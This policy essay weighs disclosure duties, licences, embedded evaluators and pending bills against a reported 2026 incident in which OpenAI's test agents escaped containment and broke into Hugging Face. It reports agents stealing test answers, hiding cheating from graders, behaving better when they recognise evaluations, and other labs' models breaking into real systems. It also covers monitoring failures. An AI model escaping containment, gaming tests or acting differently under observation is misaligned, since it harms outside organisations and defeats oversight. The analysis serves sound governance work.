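A wider definition would still have needed a short deadline to guarantee a report before the break-in. If SB 53 had covered any takeover of a developer's systems by its own agents, and the clock had started with the alarm on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. In practice, the clock might not have started on 27 June, because the staff who investigated the alarm thought the test could continue. Any report would also have gone to an office with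 no power to halt the test.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

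The request would bring internal tests within the law, which is an improvement. But OpenAI's monitoring was already in place and working in June, and the people who received the alarm let the test continue. A duty to monitor would achieve more if it also specified which alarms must stop a test and who may restart it.

### What disclosure set off

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, though no regulator had ordered it to. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and got into the systems of real organisations.

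A spot check would almost certainly have missed them. If each of the four incidents had left its evidence in a single transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a

1,000 × 4 ÷ 141,000 ≈ 2.8%

chance of finding even one. The incidents may have spread over more transcripts than that, which would improve the odds, but an auditor would still need access to nearly all of a developer's records and software to search them.

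In late July KQED cautioned that the silence of Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean that nothing similar had happened to them. Within weeks Meta said that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, and Google later made its own admission. Anyone who judged the companies by their public records in June would have concluded that none of them had this problem.

This is good evidence that one company's disclosure can make others look for the same fault. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is another reason to share such findings widely. But the evidence supports publicity in general more than SB 53, which had compelled none of these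 announcements. Hugging Face had also published first, and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but it had less chance of keeping quiet than a company whose agents had left no trace.

The announcement also led OpenAI to pause some work. OpenAI says it had shut down all work with the affected family of research models by 23 July, though it found and closed one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the break-in, and of models derived from it. Axios reported that a month later OpenAI was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra. These pauses probably reduced risk while they lasted, but OpenAI chose what they covered and would also choose when to end them.

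California's attorney general announced an investigation, Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state officials asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena goes beyond disclosure because it can force a company to reveal facts it would rather keep private. Members of Congress also demanded records but got little.

The outside review was narrow. METR and Redwood Research published their reports on the same day as OpenAI's own, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had limited the reviewers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had noticed odd behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. METR had said beforehand that it would answer a specific set of questions and would not look for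 root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. As a result, the public knows a good deal about what the agents did but depends on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the test continue.

Other cases came out late. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an episode in May in which agents took over a German website. When OpenAI published its detailed account of the Hugging Face case, it either did not know about the German episode or knew and had not made it public. OpenAI learned in August of a problem involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government in September. A government can't warn the people who use its systems, or check what an intruder took, until it learns of the intrusion.

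Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI faced subpoenas and hostile headlines after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, while a company that had found the same thing and said nothing would have faced neither. A duty to report reduces this disadvantage because it applies to every company, but only if companies that stay quiet expect to be found out.

### Whether a licence would have helped

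A licence required only for release would not have covered the model that drove most of the activity, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype it never intended to release.

The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the federal government was then restricting the release of GPT-5.6. The limited launch came on 26 June, the day agents took control of the internal service. News of approval for a wider release came on 8 July, the day agents got onto the internet again. During those twelve days, the government was influencing which outsiders could use the model, while the tests that would lead to the break-in were already going wrong inside the company.

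The model was probably also more likely to attack other computers in the laboratory than in customers' hands. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked the surrounding computers during the hacking test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, a regulator who examined only the finished product would have seen a much safer system than the one that broke into Hugging Face.

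A licence that covered training and internal tests would have had a better chance. An inspector with the authority to stop tests would have had the best opportunity to intervene between 5 and 7 July, after OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service and before they resumed the tests. If the restart had needed the inspector's consent, a refusal would have prevented or at least delayed the break-in that began on 11 July.

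But the inspector might have agreed to a restart. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then found another. An outsider who read only the incident file from early July would have missed the importance of the messages, just as OpenAI's leaders did. The inspector would also have needed the reports from May and enough time to connect them to the file. So a stop authority could have worked here only if OpenAI had disclosed very fully and the inspector had understood the material.

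Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in the answer. He has a good case on incident reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the bill would also have started work on mandatory audits. An auditor who checked how well a developer isolates its tests might have found the problem before May.

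It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The bill required the ability to shut down promptly, which OpenAI evidently had, since it stopped the tests within about a day of the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI also had that ability on 27 June but did not use it then.

The episode also shows that safety testing carries its own risk, whether it is done for licensing or disclosure. A regulator would demand this kind of test before granting a licence, and SB 53 expects large developers to summarise such tests. To get an accurate measurement, OpenAI had to remove the safeguards from very capable models and have those models work on attacks. A rule that requires more of these tests will increase the danger unless it also requires developers to contain the tests.

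### Tests that models can recognise or cheat

Officials who decide on licences and customers who read safety reports both depend on test results, which AI agents can distort. An agent may steal the answers, as OpenAI's tried to do, and get a score that doesn't reflect the skill being tested. Developers can accidentally encourage this. In one OpenAI training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received full credit, which made similar cheating more likely later.

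A model may also notice that it is taking a test and behave better than it otherwise would. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it can't tell them apart, the chance that it passes 20 tests without misbehaving is

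0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12%.

If it recognises 80% of the tests, it misbehaves in only 2% of them, and the chance of a clean record rises to

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 67%.

The tester would need about five times as many tests to have the same chance of catching it. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

The paper argues that when a company hides how a simple program works, as with the software some American courts use in sentencing, a judge can solve the problem by ordering the company to reveal it. But when a model behaves differently under observation, even full access to its weights and training records may not be enough. The same objection applies to institutional control. The paper discusses a proposed British law that would make evaluation mandatory, and concludes that such a mandate would be "necessary but not sufficient" if models can conceal their abilities.

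The paper rests on one person's ratings of six arrangements, and presents the patterns it finds as hypotheses. It may also be too pessimistic about the models of 2026. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from the program that marked the test, but wrote about it openly in their reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Investigators found the deception by reading that text afterwards. For now, a rule requiring developers to keep and search these records would catch a good deal that a test score doesn't reveal.

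The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the September brief, questions whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel worries that more capable agents will be better at hiding their activity, but it does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, named three conditions that came together in the summer: a goal people had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

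An outsider can check the environment much more easily than the goal. The brief found failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An inspector could examine each of these without relying on the model's behavior in a test. On 20 July OpenAI began blocking all outgoing connections from its research environment, a setting an inspector could have confirmed in a few minutes. A thorough inspection in June still couldn't have guaranteed that the environment was secure, because the agents used flaws that the software's maker didn't know about.

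## Proposals that join disclosure to a power to stop, late 2026

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the hacking tests in July 2026, and most of the information they needed to see why they should. Outsiders would have had neither. The proposals that followed the break-in would give outsiders either the information or the authority, and a few would give them both. They differ in who can see inside the company, who can halt its work, who pays the person doing the checks, and whether the rules cover internal use.

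### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such laws were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises his proposal. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

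In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sets out his three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in outside evaluators and gives them much the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, under a waiver from antitrust law.
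3. Democracies try to reach agreements with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and perhaps ending in a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

In October Anthropic gave this access to six researchers from METR, the non-profit group that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, welcomed the step but said that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Some arithmetic supports him. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts after the break-in. If six people spent five minutes on each, they would need

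141,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,960 hours

apiece, or about a working year, for one set of records. Embedded evaluators will therefore depend on software to choose what they read, and they need to be able to check that software too.

Access has already produced useful findings. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because AI was doing more of the research. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR had seen 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. Until then the public had relied mainly on what companies chose to say about how fast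 they were progressing.

Anthropic redacted large parts of the public version of that report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators. His reason for the redactions is fair, and the racing models give it some support. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and no authority with the full text could overrule it.

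Embedded evaluators can examine how developers use their own models internally, which most 2025 laws barely addressed. But they have no power to stop anything, so the arrangement is still a form of transparency.

### The White House accord and a FINRA for AI

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the executives as Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of protection:

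1. It monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The first promise covers the kind of failure that occurred in July. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test. A board committee may well have the authority to halt a project, but its members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

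Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a stronger measure in the summer: an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, member-funded body that oversees American broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their customers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong. An AI regulator with the same power would count as institutional control, provided that developers could not avoid its authority by resigning.

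Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea of a FINRA for AI, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. In the nuclear industry, private peer review at Peach Bottom likewise had too little effect until the federal regulator shut the plant. A FINRA for AI could bring in technical staff faster than an agency could hire them, but it would need a statute and a public supervisor to make its orders enforceable.

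### Audits under state law

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring frontier developers, under SB 315, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The developers will hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat until researchers changed who assigned and paid the auditors.

California's SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI risks, and its AB 1405 covers AI auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the state will soon start designating and overseeing such organisations. This could remove one weakness of the Illinois approach, because auditors who could lose official recognition for a false report would have more to worry about than losing a client. Clients would still have some influence over their auditors.

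On 18 November California also published recommendations for further legislation. According to Varona (2026), they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond in an emergency. Adopting them all would move California back towards SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. No state audit law currently lets the auditor halt a test.

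### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would give the government power to stop frontier AI work. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model by emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says such an order could cover development, deployment or internal use, so the bill has the widest reach of the main proposals.

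The Secretary would first have to find that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Few officials would have applied those words to OpenAI's discovery in early July that agents had taken over an internal service. The bill would probably have given the government better information but not the power to act on this case in time. A lesser power, such as the power to briefly delay restarting a test after an escape, would suit early warnings better.

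A second dispute is over how far the FRONTIER Act should override state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Illinois might lose its audits as a result. Trahan has since proposed a version that would displace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

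Anthropic faced the same dispute. It privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and would have let companies pay their own evaluators. Critics thought its standard for blocking a model was so high that no government would meet it. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. Amodei then proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state law.

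The AI Kill Switch Act has a simpler aim. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Companies that defy an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only operators that earn at least $500 million a year from a system, so the maximum penalty is nearly 15 times the smallest covered operator's daily revenue from that system, too much to treat as a cost of doing business.

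But the bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype. The bill may also exempt the newest and least familiar models, because an operator must have earned the $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model would have no revenue from that year, so it would be exempt if "system" means a particular model rather than a product such as ChatGPT.

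The American AI Security Act is closer to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November to replace the voluntary review in Trump's June order with a compulsory one. MeriTalk describes the procedure:

1. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, with information about its training, safety tests and planned use.
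2. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if necessary.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

The last rule protects developers from an agency that never answers, and it would probably help the law in court, since judges want prompt decisions from anyone who licenses speech. But it also means that developers could get permission just because the agency had too few staff to finish a review in time. A team that could examine only one model at a time would finish 12 reviews a year, or six if each took the full 60 days. Developers update their models often, so the agency's workload would depend heavily on which changes counted as substantial.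 The review would also come too late to prevent accidents in internal tests.

Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, which would provide the independent review that Anthropic never got in June. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

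Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further, proposing to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The House had sent Lieu's bill to its Homeland Security Committee and Gottheimer's to two other committees. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

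The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act have Republican sponsors, so four Republican votes in the Senate seem possible, but overriding a veto would be much harder. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a final bill or on what should happen to state laws.

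### Starting with disclosure

Two proposals from the autumn explain how disclosure might lead to stronger powers. In the Carnegie guide to SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California's early choices in applying "trust but verify" will shape its policy for years. The state must decide which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and which incident reports to review first. Governments that prefer licences face many of the same questions, because officials who approve models also need to know whether developers tested them properly. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 insufficient and want more capable evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents to the government, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

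Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages, with a clearer idea of where they should lead:

- **Publication.** A company names the people who can stop its work, records who made each important decision and who objected, and publishes how long it took to build each model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. It can do this alone, without revealing how its models work.
- **Contract.** An outside supervisor gets the power to halt three things: training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The companies pay into a common fund, which pays the supervisor.
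- **Law.** A statute adds licences, compulsory reports and penalties, and binds companies that would not sign.

The two times are meant to reveal what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. A year after the first model, the company has four models and the team has reviewed two. The company would have to say in advance what reviewers must complete before it takes the next step. A favourable ratio would not prove that the models were safe, since the speed of a review does not show its quality.

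In the contract stage, the duty to stop would take effect only when a set number of companies had signed, so that no company would have to slow down alone. But a company could still withdraw when a stop became expensive, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown by loosening their own promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract will bind only companies that are willing to keep to it.

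They find that almost all of fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the flight recorder, began when one party adopted one rule. They chose the fifty as illustrations, so the count doesn't show that small beginnings usually succeed. Their best example is the New York clearing house, a private association that examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them long before the law required supervision. Like the browser makers, it could exclude members from something they needed. An AI contract would need similar backing from investors, insurers, cloud companies or customers.

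The list of stops also needs to include restarting a test. In July, OpenAI's agents got out by themselves after staff restarted a test, and the company had not asked to let them out.

| Proposal | Who sees inside | Who can halt work | Who pays or chooses the checker | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR researchers | Only Anthropic | METR's donors pay | Yes |
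| White House accord | The company's own team and an outside auditor | Only the company | The company chooses | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and federal officials | The Commerce Secretary | The government pays the officials who would order a stop | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security | The government | Only for systems also offered to others |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, before release | The government | No, unless it counts as deployment |
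| Senate draft | Still in dispute | The government, subject to the courts | Still in dispute | Only release, as reported |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' contract | A supervisor inside the company | The supervisor | A common fund | Yes |

### Who will check the checkers?

Evaluators can become too close to the companies they check. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private testing firms with credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but would support something like Underwriters Laboratories, which since the 1890s has tested how products fail.

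METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. But companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and could refuse to invite it back. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If that is true, Anthropic would have considerable influence over one of its own evaluators. Paying evaluators from a common fund or a levy would reduce that influence, as long as the companies could not choose who received the money.

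Few people can do this work. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire them, while Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Both may be right, in which case a new law would initially move the same few experts from one employer to another. Evaluators also create a security risk, because their systems might be easier to break into than a developer's. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

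### Joint pauses and antitrust law

Amodei wants an antitrust waiver because competing AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. American antitrust law forbids rivals to restrict output together, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

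The American Conservative replies that the result would be a cartel protecting established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A general slowdown could help keep it ahead. These are good arguments against letting companies set the pace among themselves, but weaker ones against a limit that a public authority sets after hearing from smaller developers. Companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

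### Triggers that nobody can measure

Several proposals are vague about what would trigger the power to stop. Some would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lorica asks whether this includes a programmer who uses an AI tool to improve a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. A ban that covers such cases could halt ordinary work throughout the industry, but one that exempts them might let companies automate their research one small step at a time without ever violating it.

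A limit on the speed of progress would be just as hard to enforce. The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company can see more, and METR estimated Anthropic's rate of improvement. That estimate is good enough for a warning but too imprecise for a legal limit, because METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of it and it applied mainly to tasks that a computer can mark.

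Events make better triggers for a halt because an official can establish fairly quickly whether an agent has reached the internet without permission, monitoring has failed, or a company has skipped a test it promised to run. The law could require a short halt after any of these events, and stronger evidence for a longer one.

### Competition from China

American law cannot stop a Chinese developer, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the American industry. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead through chip controls and tighter security, and thinks the more ambitious agreements with China are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspection before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites under a 1987 treaty. But missiles and launchers are much easier to verify than the pace of research.

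How much a country loses by acting alone depends on what its government stops. A limit on the general pace of development could set American companies back months or years if China ignored it. Pausing one dangerous test for two weeks, while inspectors find out how the agents escaped, would reduce their lead very little. Foreign competition is therefore a much weaker objection to giving somebody the authority to order a short stop than to slowing the whole industry alone.
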